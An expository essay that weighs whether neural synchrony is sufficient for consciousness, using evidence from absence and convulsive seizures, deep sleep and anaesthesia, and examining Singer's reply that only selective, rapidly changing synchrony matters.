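# Seizures, Deep Sleep and the Claim That Neural Synchrony Suffices for Consciousness

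## Neural synchrony and the theories that link it to consciousness

Neural synchrony is a consistent timing relation between the activity of different neurons or brain areas. It occurs throughout the mammalian brain, at many frequencies and over distances from a fraction of a millimetre to the width of the head. Since 1990, several theories have given it a central role in consciousness. They hold that a person sees a red ball as one thing, or sees it at all, because the neurons that respond to its colour, shape and movement fire in a coordinated rhythm. Deep sleep and absence seizures, which are brief lapses of awareness that mostly affect children, challenge these theories. In both, huge numbers of neurons fall into a shared rhythm while awareness fades or disappears.

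The dispute also matters for brain emulation, a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's activity closely enough to reproduce its mental functions. An emulation has to copy the fine timing between neurons if consciousness depends on it, but could leave out much of that timing if consciousness depends on some coarser feature of brain activity.

### Spikes, field potentials and the EEG

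Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold. Excitatory inputs push the voltage towards that threshold, and inhibitory inputs hold it down. The effect of each input fades quickly, so inputs that arrive together are much better at making a neuron fire than the same number spread out in time. This is the basic reason to think timing could matter.

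A fine electrode in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, picks up the spikes of the neurons nearest its tip. It also picks up the local field potential, a slower voltage swing that comes mostly from the input currents of many neurons in the surrounding tissue. *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (Crick and Koch, 1990) reprints a recording of both signals in a cat's visual cortex as a bar of light moves through the part of the visual field to which the neurons respond. The field potential rises and falls 35 to 45 times a second, and the spikes cluster near its most negative points.

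The electroencephalogram, or EEG, uses electrodes on the scalp, each of which registers the summed activity of a large patch of cortex. Contributions that are out of step mostly cancel, so a tall wave means that many cells are going through the same voltage changes at about the same time.

Neurons beneath an oscillating field potential do not necessarily spike together. Suppose the field potential oscillates at 40 cycles a second and each neuron fires five spikes a second, always near the same point in the cycle. Each neuron then fires in one cycle out of eight. If the neurons skip cycles independently of one another, any two of them will fire in the same cycle about once in 64 cycles, which is less than once a second. A researcher recording only that pair would see few coincidences, despite the population's strong rhythm. Neighbouring neurons can also fire closely together while their patch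 of cortex keeps no steady timing relation with a patch elsewhere. Calling a brain "synchronised" is therefore not very informative without specifying the scale and the frequency.

### How researchers measure phase locking

The phase of a rhythm is its position within the current cycle, expressed as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. Two signals are phase-locked at a given frequency if the difference between their phases stays the same from one observation to the next. The usual measure is the phase-locking value:

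PLV = | (1/N) Σ exp( i (φ₁(n) − φ₂(n)) ) |

Here N is the number of observations, the sum runs over all of them, and φ₁(n) and φ₂(n) are the phases of the two signals in observation n. Each term stands for an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of the phase difference. The formula averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. Bastos and Schoffelen (2016), in *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls*, illustrate it with four observations:

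- Locked: differences of 90, 90, 90 and 90 degrees. All the arrows point the same way, and the value is 1.
- Unlocked: differences of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The arrows cancel, and the value is 0.

The two signals in the locked pair are never simultaneous, since one always trails the other by a quarter of a cycle. The measure captures how consistent that lag is. It also works for spikes. *Local field potentials and single unit dynamics in motor cortex*, a study of freely moving macaques, took the phase of the field potential at each spike, represented each phase as an arrow, and averaged the arrows.

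This number overstates synchrony in small samples, because a handful of arrows in random directions rarely cancels completely. With ten random observations, the expected value is already around 0.28. Scalp recordings can also inflate it. *EEG based zero-phase phase-locking value (PLV) and effects of spatial filtering* (2017) describes how brain tissue, skull and skin smear the electrical signal, so two neighbouring electrodes may pick up the same source and appear perfectly locked. A high value between nearby scalp electrodes is therefore weak evidence that two separate groups of neurons are in step.

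### Two rhythms of reduced awareness

A child in an absence seizure stops what she is doing and stares blankly. She usually does not answer when someone speaks to her. Within seconds, or half a minute at most, the seizure ends as abruptly as it began, usually without any period of confusion. Meanwhile the EEG shows a spike-and-wave discharge over both halves of the brain: a sharp deflection followed by a slow, rounded one, repeating about 3 times a second in children and faster in rodents. (The "spike" here is a feature of the EEG trace and not the spike of a single neuron.)

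Tononi and Koch (2008), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, describe the discharge as cycles in which large numbers of neurons fire together and then fall silent, though recordings from single neurons are needed to show how closely individual cells follow the EEG. They also stress how much the seizures vary. Some children keep tapping or counting through a seizure but fail at anything harder, and the same child may be more responsive in one seizure than in the next. "Loss of consciousness" is thus a rough label, because observers mainly see a loss of responses.

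The slow oscillation is the rhythm of deep sleep, at about 1 cycle a second or slower. Cortical neurons fire at rates typical of waking for up to a second or so, then fall silent for a tenth of a second or more. Tononi and Koch report that virtually every cortical neuron takes part and that connections within the cortex keep them synchronized, which is why the EEG of a deep sleeper shows large slow waves.

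A person in deep sleep lies still and hardly reacts to the surroundings. When researchers wake people from this stage early in the night and ask what was going through their minds, many report nothing. Later in the night, reports from non-REM sleep, the broader category that includes deep sleep, grow longer and more dreamlike. People woken from REM sleep, the stage of rapid eye movements, almost always describe a dream. A sleeping person may well be conscious, so the relevant contrast here is between early deep sleep and all other states.

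The rhythms of deep sleep and seizures are slow, while synchrony theories are mostly about the gamma band, roughly 30 to 100 cycles a second. But slow synchrony does not exclude fast synchrony, and neurons often fire in the gamma range during the active phase of the slow oscillation. Tononi and Koch judged in 2008 that nobody had yet settled whether gamma synchrony disappears in early deep sleep or in seizures.

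### The binding problem and Crick and Koch's proposal

Synchrony theories began with the binding problem, the question of how neurons scattered across the brain come to act as a unit in perception. Different areas of the visual cortex specialise in different features, such as motion or colour. The macaque may have as many as two dozen of these areas, and no one has found a single area whose neurons correspond to everything the animal sees. Crick and Koch give the example of a friend talking to you. One set of neurons responds to the movement of the face, another to its hue, and others in the auditory cortex to the words, but you perceive one person speaking.

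A dedicated neuron for each object would solve the binding problem, but there are far too many possible combinations of shape, colour, depth and position. Evolution can wire in some combinations, and practice can strengthen others, such as the letters of a familiar alphabet. Crick and Koch were mainly concerned with combinations a person has never seen before, whose features the brain has to join within a fraction of a second.

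The theorist Christoph von der Malsburg had already suggested that neurons responding to the same object signal that they belong together by firing at about the same time. Tononi and Koch illustrate this with a scene containing a red square and a green cross. Neurons for red, green, square and cross all become active, and their firing rates would be much the same if the square were green and the cross red. If the "red" and "square" neurons fire together, and the "green" and "cross" neurons fire together at a slightly different moment, the pairing is clear. In this stimulus-specific synchrony, only neurons that respond to features of the same object fire together, and which neurons do so changes with the stimulus. The neurons that fire together form an assembly, a group that temporarily acts together to represent one content.

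Recordings from cats gave the idea some empirical support. Crick and Koch cite an experiment on two neurons about 7 millimetres apart in the visual cortex. When one long bar moved across both neurons' parts of the visual field, their oscillations, at about 50 cycles a second, were more strongly correlated than when two shorter bars moved there separately. The same two neurons were stimulated in each case, and the difference was whether the stimulus was one object or two.

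Most such experiments, however, used lightly anaesthetised cats, and Crick and Koch concede that nobody knew how aware the animals were. Similar oscillations in alert cats suggest that the anaesthetic did not cause them. But if the grouping also occurs in an animal that perceives nothing, then this mechanism of visual processing can operate without consciousness.

Revonsuo and Newman (1999), in *Binding and Consciousness*, credit Crick and Koch as the first to connect binding explicitly to a theory of consciousness. In that theory, attention selects an object, and feedback pathways then synchronise the neurons that respond to its features, probably at 40 to 70 cycles a second. This synchronised activity places the object in working memory, which holds a few items for several seconds. The rhythm joins the information these neurons already carry but adds none. Crick and Koch admitted that no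 experiment supported the link from oscillation to memory. But the theory could explain why people can attend to so little at once, if only a few distinct oscillations can coexist.

### From binding to large-scale synchrony

The neurophysiologist Wolf Singer, whose laboratory produced some of the early cat recordings, developed the most detailed version of binding by synchrony. Singer (2015), in *The Ongoing Search for the Neuronal Correlate of Consciousness*, starts from the fact that an oscillating neuron alternates between being easy to excite and being so inhibited that it barely responds to input. Spikes from another group of neurons get through if they arrive when the neuron is excitable and mostly fail otherwise. The brain can therefore allow or block communication between two groups by shifting their frequency or phase, without changing the connections between them. People move their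 eyes about four times a second when scanning a scene, and Singer argues that neuronal assemblies must form and dissolve at a similar pace.

Singer and the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni extended this account of perception into a theory of consciousness. Closer To Truth's *Singer and Melloni’s Large-Scale Synchrony*, a summary that Melloni verified in July 2025, states the central claim that consciousness emerges from transient synchronisation across distant, specialised brain regions, typically in the gamma band. Slower theta rhythms, at roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second, often pace these episodes. The theory is meant to explain why experience is unified, continuous over time and highly varied in content, why only some brain activity becomes conscious, and how that activity differs from the rest.

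Melloni, Singer and colleagues tested the idea in 2007 with words that people saw on some trials and missed on others because of a masking image. Local synchrony was similar in both cases. About 180 milliseconds after a word appeared, a brief burst of gamma synchrony linked electrodes over the back, top and front of the head, but only when people saw the word. In a further experiment, unseen words still affected how fast people classified a related word, so the brain had processed their meaning. These unseen words raised gamma activity without producing the long-distance synchrony. Depth of processing alone therefore does not explain why only seen words produced it.

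In 2009, Gaillard and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of people with epilepsy. They again found more long-distance synchrony for visible words, but in the beta band, below gamma, and 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appeared. Singer suggests, perhaps rightly, that they may have missed an earlier event because they mostly compared sites within a single area or at most between the two hemispheres. In both studies, long-distance synchrony accompanied seeing a word, but its timing and frequency differed.

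### Necessary, sufficient or merely present

The claim that synchrony "underlies" consciousness can mean several things. It can mean that a certain kind of synchrony is necessary, so that nobody is ever conscious without it. One clear case of experience without that synchrony would refute this claim. It can also mean that the synchrony is sufficient, so that consciousness is present wherever that synchrony occurs. Strong synchrony in a person who is aware of nothing would count against this, which is why seizures and deep sleep are relevant. Synchrony may also merely accompany consciousness without producing it.

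Tononi and Koch take this last possibility seriously. They argue that the brain is so densely connected that synchrony is bound to arise, and to change whenever patterns of activity change, and that it occurs in regions that probably contribute nothing to consciousness. They tentatively conclude that synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness but may be necessary for it, at least in mammals. Even if it is necessary, they doubt that binding explains why, because an experience of pure blue or total darkness has no separate features to bind. This objection is stronger against the original binding proposal than against Singer and Melloni's theory, which holds that long-range synchrony brings a content into awareness whether or not it has parts.

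The word experiments cannot establish which of these readings is correct, because they show only that synchrony and seeing vary together. A better test would be to change spike timing without changing firing rates and check whether experience changes.

Synchrony theorists have made different claims. Closer To Truth's summary says that consciousness is the brain's large-scale synchrony in motion, which would make synchrony both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Singer's own 2015 paper is more careful. Singer writes that oscillation and synchrony are as much a part of ordinary neural processing as firing rates are, so "without further specification" they cannot be the neural correlate of consciousness. Singer proposes the spatial scale, precision and stability of synchrony as more specific signs.

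The theory may be meant to explain either the state of being conscious or the content of consciousness. The state, which neurologists often call the level of consciousness, is what a person loses in early deep sleep. The content is the particular experience a person is having, such as seeing one word and not another. Melloni and Singer's volunteers were awake throughout, so their results concern content, whereas seizures and deep sleep change the state.

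A mechanism could make a brain conscious without determining what it is conscious of, or the reverse. Crick and Koch make a similar point about the brainstem system that keeps the cortex awake. They say that explaining consciousness by that system is a little like treating the electrical supply as the characteristic part of a television set. Long-range gamma synchrony might determine which word an awake person sees but be unable to make a sleeping brain conscious. A theorist who claims only that much can accept strong synchrony in an unconscious brain, but anyone who identifies consciousness with large-scale synchrony has to explain why the synchrony of a seizure or of deep sleep is the wrong kind.

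## The argument that synchrony is not enough

A generalised seizure, which involves networks in both halves of the brain, produces hypersynchrony: synchrony far stronger or more widespread than in normal waking activity. Tononi and Koch use this fact against the idea that synchrony unifies an experience and thereby makes it conscious. If that were right, they argue, a cortex firing hypersynchronously should achieve the greatest possible binding, but consciousness "vanishes rather than become more vivid". In steps, the argument is:

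1. If synchronous firing across the cortex is enough for consciousness, then anyone whose cortical neurons fire in widespread synchrony is conscious.
2. During a generalised seizure, cortical neurons fire in widespread synchrony.
3. During at least some generalised seizures, the person is not conscious.
4. Therefore, synchronous firing across the cortex is not enough for consciousness.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and one case is enough to make premise 3 true. *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* includes impaired consciousness in its definitions of both absence and tonic-clonic seizures, but adds that the severity of the impairment varies. Because consciousness can be impaired without being lost, the argument has to rest on the most severe seizures.

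Tononi and Koch's wording also suggests that more binding should mean more vivid experience, but the argument does not depend on that assumption. If consciousness switches on once synchrony is strong and widespread enough, a seizure should switch it on too, since its synchrony exceeds that of ordinary waking life.

### The tonic phase of a convulsive seizure

A synchrony theorist could argue that the pauses between bursts of firing, not the synchrony, cause the loss of awareness in an absence seizure. Parts of the parietal cortex are also usually less active than normal in these seizures, so reduced activity might explain the whole loss of awareness.

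Convulsive seizures are harder to explain this way. They usually begin with a tonic phase, in which the muscles stiffen and neural activity greatly increases, followed by a clonic phase, in which the arms and legs jerk and neurons alternate between bursts and silence. Tononi and Koch single out the tonic phase because people seem to lose consciousness while their neurons are "excessively and synchronously active, rather than inactive". *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* similarly contrasts absence seizures, in which activity in frontal and parietal areas falls, with the tonic phase, in which metabolism rises widely across those areas.

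Juan, Górska and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct signatures of loss of consciousness in focal impaired awareness*, used electrodes inside patients' skulls to compare 50 seizures that started in one area and developed into a convulsion with 129 that impaired awareness without a convulsion. In the convulsive seizures, high-gamma power (the strength of activity at 80 to 150 cycles a second) more than doubled in every region during the first half of the seizure and was more than three times its baseline in the second. Muscle activity explained only about 1.3 per cent of the variance in the brain signal.

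In three more convulsive seizures, the team recorded neurons more than 2 centimetres from where the seizure began. Once the convulsion started, firing rates averaged 83, 216 and 235 per cent above baseline. These averages cover both the tonic and the clonic phase, and slow waves grew stronger, so silences in firing may have contributed to unresponsiveness later on. But firing increased as soon as the convulsion began, so a general shutdown of the cortex cannot explain why these patients were unresponsive.

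All the patients were unresponsive during the convulsion, but this alone is weak evidence that they were unconscious, because someone whose muscles have locked cannot obey a command even if conscious. Better evidence is that patients had stopped answering or following commands before their muscles stiffened in about nine out of ten of the convulsive seizures where Juan and colleagues could test this.

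The synchrony of the tonic phase is less clear. Juan and colleagues found that recording sites joined the convulsive seizures at scattered times, with 23 per cent doing so more than a second apart, compared with 10 per cent in the other seizures. High-gamma power did peak at similar times across the brain, but activity at two sites can strengthen together without the individual cycles lining up. The researchers doubt that increased synchrony in the cortex explains the loss of consciousness in these seizures.

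Other work also suggests that synchrony does not peak in the tonic phase. *Dynamic control of modeled tonic-clonic seizure states with closed-loop stimulation* cites human recordings in which firing rates are very high at the start of a seizure and then decline, while EEG signals are more coherent, or consistently timed relative to one another, in the clonic phase than in the tonic phase. Beverlin and Netoff (2011), in *Disruption of tonic-clonic seizures using periodic stimulation of model neurons*, describe a similar pattern in slices of brain tissue, where synchrony between neighbouring neurons falls during the tonic phase and rises towards the end of the seizure.

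The tonic phase still has a strong shared rhythm at the scale of the EEG. *Electroencephalography in the Diagnosis of Genetic Generalized Epilepsy Syndromes* describes this pattern, which is visible only if muscle relaxants keep the convulsion from obscuring the signal. A faint rhythm of 20 to 40 cycles a second sometimes appears for a few seconds. A widespread rhythm of 10 to 12 cycles a second then grows taller and slower, and the jerking begins when it slows to about 4 cycles a second. Waves this tall imply synchrony across large populations of cells, even if neighbouring cells do not match closely spike for spike.

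Tononi and Koch's description of activity as "extremely high and synchronous" combines two features that seem to peak at different points in the seizure. The tonic phase is strong evidence that intense activity does not guarantee consciousness, but weaker evidence that synchrony does not. The clonic phase has greater synchrony but also more periods of silence. The argument still holds, because it requires only widespread synchrony in an unconscious person, but the tonic phase rules out other explanations less cleanly than it first appears to.

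### The parallel case from early sleep

Healthy people provide a similar case every night in deep sleep. Tononi and Massimini (2008), in *Why Does Consciousness Fade in Early Sleep?*, consider several explanations for this loss of consciousness and find problems with each. The cortex can't have shut down, because its neurons fire on average about as often as in quiet wakefulness, and it still receives sensory signals.

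A loss of synchrony does not explain the change well either. Long-distance synchrony in the theta band may accompany conscious perception in people who are awake, but it increases in non-REM sleep. Recordings from inside neurons show that gamma activity also continues in non-REM sleep. Some researchers have found less gamma synchrony in non-REM sleep than in waking, but others have found it equally low in REM sleep, when people usually have vivid dreams.

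Deep sleep avoids one weakness of the seizure argument because it occurs in healthy brains and cannot be dismissed as a malfunction. But it is less useful for ruling out neuronal silence as the cause of unconsciousness. An average firing rate can look normal even if neurons repeatedly fall silent, and those interruptions may matter a great deal. The theta result also challenges Singer and Melloni's view but does not refute it, because they do not claim that theta synchrony alone produces consciousness.

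### Synchrony may still be necessary

Synchrony in unconscious people, however many are studied, cannot show that consciousness is possible without it. A car with a full tank and a dead battery does not start, but it still needs fuel. Tononi and Koch therefore reject the claim that synchrony is sufficient for consciousness but leave open whether it is necessary.

If the reports of low gamma synchrony in REM sleep are right, they count against the claim that synchrony is necessary for consciousness. Tononi and Koch also raise two theoretical objections to the idea that binding by synchrony makes a state conscious.

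The first objection is that simple experiences, such as total darkness, seem to leave nothing to bind, but Tononi and Koch weaken it later in the same article. They argue that darkness is highly informative because it rules out a vast number of other experiences, and that nobody can experience the left half of the visual field independently of the right. If so, even a completely dark scene has parts that form a whole, and a synchrony theorist can say that something has to join them.

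The second objection is that silent neurons carry information too. When a person sees a red square, the silence of neurons that respond to green helps specify that it is red. Tononi and Koch compare this to an orchestra, whose sound depends on which instruments are playing and which are not. Synchrony can link only neurons that fire, so it appears to leave out part of what determines the experience.

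A synchrony theorist could reply that synchrony only has to group the active neurons, and that the silence of the others provides the contrast. This seems reasonable if synchrony is one ingredient of consciousness among several, but less convincing if synchronous neurons are supposed to be the entire basis of an experience. The objection also relies on Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the number of distinct states a system can enter as a whole, so that silent neurons matter as well as active ones.

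In *A framework for consciousness*, Crick and Koch (2003) write that they no longer consider synchronised firing, such as oscillations at 40 cycles a second, sufficient for consciousness. They suggest instead that it helps a newly forming assembly of neurons compete with others. The assembly representing a single bar in an otherwise empty visual field might face no serious competition and so need no synchrony. An assembly that has already won might also sustain itself without synchrony for a while. On this view, synchrony often helps a content enter consciousness but may not be necessary for it to do so.

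### Slow rhythms and gamma rhythms

The largest gap in the argument is that premises 1 and 2 may refer to different kinds of synchrony. Spike-and-wave discharges, the slow oscillation and the main rhythm of the tonic phase are all far slower than the gamma rhythms that most of the theories are about. A gamma theorist can therefore agree that slow synchrony is not enough for consciousness and reply that they never claimed it was.

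The term "desynchronised" hides this mismatch. Neurologists use it for the EEG of an alert person because that EEG lacks tall, slow waves. But Ahmed and Cash point out in *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* (2013) that visual stimuli produce small gamma rhythms in this state, and that groups of neurons in the visual cortex fire together within individual gamma cycles. An alert brain therefore contains plenty of synchrony, but in smaller groups and at higher frequencies than a sleeping one.

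To refute the gamma theories, a critic must show gamma synchrony in an unconscious person. The high-gamma activity that Juan and colleagues recorded does not quite meet this requirement. Most of its frequency range lies at the top of the gamma band or above it, and power measures the strength of a rhythm at one site, whereas the theories concern the rhythm's timing across sites. The team also measured "phase-locked high gamma", the tendency of high-gamma activity at an electrode to rise and fall in step with a slower rhythm at the same electrode. This does not directly measure whether two distant areas share a gamma rhythm.

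Epileptic gamma may also differ from the normal kind. *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?* notes evidence that the very fast oscillations linked to epilepsy, typically above 70 to 100 cycles a second, come from a different neuronal process than healthy oscillations at the same frequencies. This is a fair reply to the seizure evidence, but if two rhythms of the same frequency can differ in this way, a theory has to specify more than a frequency band.

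Findings on gamma activity in deep sleep conflict. *Reduction in cortical gamma synchrony during depolarized state of slow wave activity* cites EEG studies in which gamma power and coherence were lowest in slow-wave sleep, but also a human study in which gamma power was highest then. Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over the active and silent phases of the slow oscillation, which can hide strong gamma activity in the active phase. The paper itself found reduced gamma synchrony in mice during the active phase, which fits the claim that gamma synchrony suffices for consciousness.

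Anaesthesia provides better evidence against the gamma theories. Tononi and Koch cite experiments in which gamma synchrony increased as rats lost the reflex that turns them upright, a rough sign of losing consciousness. *Large-Scale Information Flow in Conscious and Unconscious States*, a study of monkeys with electrodes on the surface of the brain, found a gamma-band network spread fairly uniformly over the cortex under anaesthesia. This network did not stand out when the animals were awake. But the method detects only steady interactions, so it could easily have missed brief gamma synchrony in the waking monkeys. The result suggests that widespread, steady gamma synchrony is not enough for consciousness, though a more changeable kind might be.

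### Which sufficiency claims fail

Whether seizures and sleep refute "the" synchrony theory depends on what the theory says is sufficient. There are at least four possibilities:

1. *Any widespread synchrony is sufficient, whatever its frequency.* Seizures and deep sleep refute this claim, provided that at least some of the people concerned really are unconscious.
2. *More synchrony means more consciousness.* This fails for the same reason. Synchrony at the scale of the EEG is much greater in a spike-and-wave discharge than in ordinary waking, while awareness is the same at best and usually much reduced. A theorist could still hold that consciousness increases with synchrony up to a point and then declines, but would have to explain why it declines.
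3. *Gamma synchrony is sufficient in any brain.* Slow rhythms cannot refute this claim. The results from anaesthetised rats and monkeys count against it, but their unconsciousness is an inference from behaviour and drug dose. Stronger evidence would come from measuring gamma phase locking between distant areas in the same people when they are awake and when they are unconscious, with separate results for the active phase of the slow oscillation.
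4. *Gamma synchrony is sufficient in an otherwise healthy, waking brain.* Seizures, deep sleep and anaesthesia do not test this claim, because none of them leaves the brain healthy and awake. The relevant counterexample would be an alert person whose brain shows long-range gamma synchrony in response to a word that the person does not see.

The fourth claim is the safest, but it explains much less than the others because it covers only the content of consciousness and assumes the waking state. Some theorists may want no more than that. Tononi and Koch themselves define the neural correlate of a particular experience as the smallest set of mechanisms that are "jointly sufficient" for it, and synchrony could be one member of that set. Theorists who want synchrony to explain the conscious state as well can turn to Singer's answer to the seizure argument, which is that the synchrony must be selective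 and change quickly.

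## The reply that only selective synchrony matters

According to the refined synchrony claim, consciousness needs selective, rapidly changing synchrony against a largely desynchronised background. If so, the synchrony of seizures and deep sleep is the wrong kind, because it involves too many neurons at once and prevents smaller groups from forming. Singer set out this position in *State or content of consciousness?* (2015), a reply to the neuroscientist Valdas Noreika. In *It's Not Just About the Contents*, Noreika had complained that Singer explained how a particular content, such as a word on a screen, enters consciousness but said little about what makes a brain conscious at all. Singer accepted much of the criticism and responded with an account of the conscious state. The reply discusses deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma, and its reasoning extends naturally to seizures.

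### From a desynchronised background to an assembly

Singer begins with about half a dozen systems deep in the brain that regulate the cortex as a whole. They adjust the balance between excitation and inhibition and change how a neuron adds up its inputs over time and along its branches. These changes affect which rhythms dominate, how far synchrony extends and how well signals spread.

In an alert person, the settings keep cortical activity largely uncorrelated, which makes it high-dimensional. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the activity. One number is enough for a hundred neurons whose activity always rises and falls together, but a hundred numbers are needed if each neuron varies independently. Singer thinks the cortex works best near the "edge of chaos", a regime between rigid order and disorder in which a network can branch into many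 different patterns.

A sight, a memory or a shift of attention makes some neurons oscillate together at high frequency. This correlates their activity and so lowers its dimensionality. Singer treats this temporary pattern, called a synchronised assembly, as the result of a computation. The assembly stands out because most of the surrounding activity remains uncorrelated, and it dissolves when the content changes.

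Most experiences involve several assemblies, which the brain has to relate to one another. Singer proposes that it does this through partial correlations, timing relations that link some neurons and leave out others. Cross-frequency coupling, in which the phase of a slow rhythm controls the strength or timing of a faster one, may help. Global synchrony would prevent this linking, because if all neurons already fire in step, no subset can stand out by synchronising. Singer therefore thinks it is no coincidence that deep sleep, anaesthesia and most forms of coma involve slow oscillations that are synchronised over considerable distances.

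This account makes consciousness a matter of degree. As activity becomes less complex, functions that rely on widely distributed assemblies should fail first, and simple reactions to striking stimuli should last longest. Singer finds this pattern as people pass from alertness through drowsiness to sleep. It would also fit the children who keep tapping through an absence seizure but fail at anything harder. The prediction is not very distinctive, though, since almost any theory of brain function implies that hard tasks fail before easy ones.

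A more serious difficulty is that the argument does not distinguish slow timing from fast timing. The active phase of the slow oscillation can last half a second or more, long enough for 20 gamma cycles at 40 cycles a second. At the rate of regrouping Singer proposes, two successive sets of assemblies could in principle form within one active phase. Slow global synchrony would rule out selective grouping only if it also disrupted the fast timing within that phase. It may well do so, but that needs separate evidence. A spike-and-wave discharge leaves less time for assemblies to form, because at 3 cycles a second each cycle lasts only a third of a second, and neurons are silent for part of it.

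Singer still holds the core of this view. In *The Mind–Matter Dichotomy* (Singer, 2025), the strength of a neuron's firing represents a feature, such as red, while the phase relations between oscillating neurons represent which features belong together. Because contents and their relations keep changing, the binding has to be flexible. The 2025 version is broader, allowing assemblies to express their unity through synchrony "or other signatures of coherence". These presumably include the travelling waves and interference patterns that Singer also discusses in networks of oscillators. The broader theory may be more realistic for a brain in which signals take time to travel, but it is harder to refute, because a researcher who found no synchrony during a conscious experience would also have to rule out the other forms of coherence.

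### Fifteen ways to group four features

The scene with a red square and a green cross shows what global synchrony would cost. Four groups of neurons are active, one each for red, square, green and cross. Suppose that any two groups either fire in synchrony or do not, and that groups in synchrony with the same partner are also in synchrony with each other. The four can then sort themselves into assemblies in 15 ways:

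| Pattern | Number of groupings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1 | red + square + green + cross |
| Three together, one apart | 4 | red + square + green / cross |
| Two pairs | 3 | red + square / green + cross |
| One pair, two apart | 6 | red + square / green / cross |
| All four apart | 1 | red / square / green / cross |

If all 15 groupings were equally likely, learning which one had occurred would provide log₂ 15, or about 3.9, bits of information. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The number of possible groupings grows quickly with more features. Ten groups of neurons can form 115,975 groupings, which can provide up to 16.8 bits.

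A brain in global synchrony always shows the grouping in the top row. Since only one outcome is possible, the grouping provides log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information. The neurons' firing rates might still indicate that red, green, a square and a cross are all present, but their timing would not indicate whether the square is red or green.

The bottom row would also provide 0 bits by this measure if it never changed, as would a brain whose neurons never synchronised. The example therefore favours synchrony that varies with the stimulus, but it does not show that less synchrony is always better.

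It also gives a maximum that a real brain would rarely reach. If the scene always contains one square and one cross, one red and the other green, only two of the 15 groupings match a possible scene, so the grouping carries at most 1 bit. The brain can use that bit only if other neurons respond differently to the two groupings. An experimenter with enough electrodes could decode a timing pattern that has no effect on anything else the brain does.

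### Is the reply ad hoc?

Selectivity was part of binding by synchrony from the start, so synchrony theorists did not add it in response to the objection that seizures are synchronous, as a critic might suspect. The idea was to keep the features of different objects apart, and on that view a seizure is a failure of binding. Tononi and Koch's suggestion that hypersynchrony should produce the greatest possible binding therefore fails as an objection to that view, although it does count against the claim that synchrony as such makes a brain conscious.

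Evidence for a role of desynchronisation predates the objection that Tononi and Koch published in 2008. Singer describes a 2004 study by Gross and colleagues of the attentional blink, in which people usually miss the second of two targets if it appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. When people detected both targets, long-distance synchrony in the beta band increased for each target and dropped more sharply in between. Singer suggests that the drop helped to keep the two targets separate, which is what one would expect if the refined claim is right.

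The newer part of the reply explains the conscious state by a desynchronised, high-dimensional background. Singer admits that Noreika's comments would have forced a clearer distinction in the original paper between the conscious state and conscious processing. He identifies the correlate of the conscious state as highly complex dynamics, which is very close to rival theories on which consciousness needs a large repertoire of neural states. I would not call this an evasion, but it is a real concession. Singer keeps synchrony as part of the explanation of content but largely gives it up as the explanation of why a brain is conscious at all.

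The refined claim also makes predictions that the simpler one does not. If a strong common rhythm took over an awake person's cortex, they should still detect features but start to confuse which ones belong together. Shown a red square and a green cross, they might report a green square and a red cross. Awareness should also peak at an intermediate level of synchrony, because the grouping is fixed at both extremes. The claim would be false if someone had a rich, changing experience while their whole cortex stayed locked in one pattern at both fast and slow timescales.

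Singer gives no figure for how much background synchrony is too much. Without one, a defender can always describe the synchrony of an unconscious brain as too global and that of a conscious brain as selective enough. To prevent this, researchers would have to set the threshold before they knew whether the person was conscious.

### Evidence from cats and masked words

The evidence for stimulus-specific synchrony goes back to recordings from the visual cortex of cats. In *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex* (1989), Gray and Singer showed the animals bars of light at the orientation that best activated the neurons near the electrode. The neurons fired rhythmically at about 40 cycles a second, in step with the local field potential. The oscillations in this potential were largest when the bar had the orientation and direction of movement that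 the local neurons responded to most strongly.

Gray and Singer also recorded from the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. They found no firing oscillations there between 20 and 70 cycles a second, and concluded that the rhythm arises within the cortex. If the cortex had only received the rhythm from the eyes or the thalamus, it would be weak evidence about how the cortex groups features.

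These results concern neurons close to a single electrode. A companion paper, *Oscillatory responses in cat visual cortex exhibit inter-columnar synchronization* (Gray, König, Engel and Singer, 1989), reported synchrony between separate columns of neurons that reflected global properties of the stimulus. That is closer to binding, as in the experiment with one long bar and two short ones.

Binocular rivalry connects this selectivity to perception. Each eye sees a different image, and the viewer perceives one at a time. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, a 2017 review, describes an experiment in which gamma synchrony indicated which of two incompatible images a cat was perceiving. Singer adds that, in early visual areas, synchrony tracked the perceived image better than firing rates did. This is important support for a theory based on timing, which requires cases where timing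 changes and firing rates do not. But a cat cannot describe what it sees, and Singer concedes that stronger local synchrony may only help a signal spread through the cortex.

Melloni, Molina and colleagues avoided the problem of animal reports in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception* by testing 15 people over 320 trials each. A word appeared for 33 milliseconds between two masks, and the volunteers then judged whether a second word was the same. The researchers made the first word visible or invisible by changing the brightness of the masks. Volunteers answered correctly in 94.5 per cent of trials when the word was visible and 52.2 per cent when it was not, which is no better than guessing.

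The team recorded from 64 scalp electrodes and averaged the phase locking over all 2,016 pairs. Between 80 and 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, phase locking at 50 to 57 cycles a second was higher for visible words. The episode of phase locking lasted about 100 milliseconds, though the difference was statistically significant for only about 50.

Singer's later summary dates this burst to about 180 milliseconds after the word. The discrepancy may arise because Singer counted from the first mask, which appeared 67 milliseconds before the word. The significant period runs from 147 to 197 milliseconds after that mask.

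Melloni and colleagues also checked whether the smearing of signals across the scalp could explain the result. Smearing produces no time lag, but the lags in their data varied and did not cluster around zero. Distant electrodes also synchronised more often than close ones. The statistical evidence is modest. The main difference had a p-value of 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers chose the window of time and frequency for it after searching many. They used a permutation test to limit false positives from the search, but the result still needs replication.

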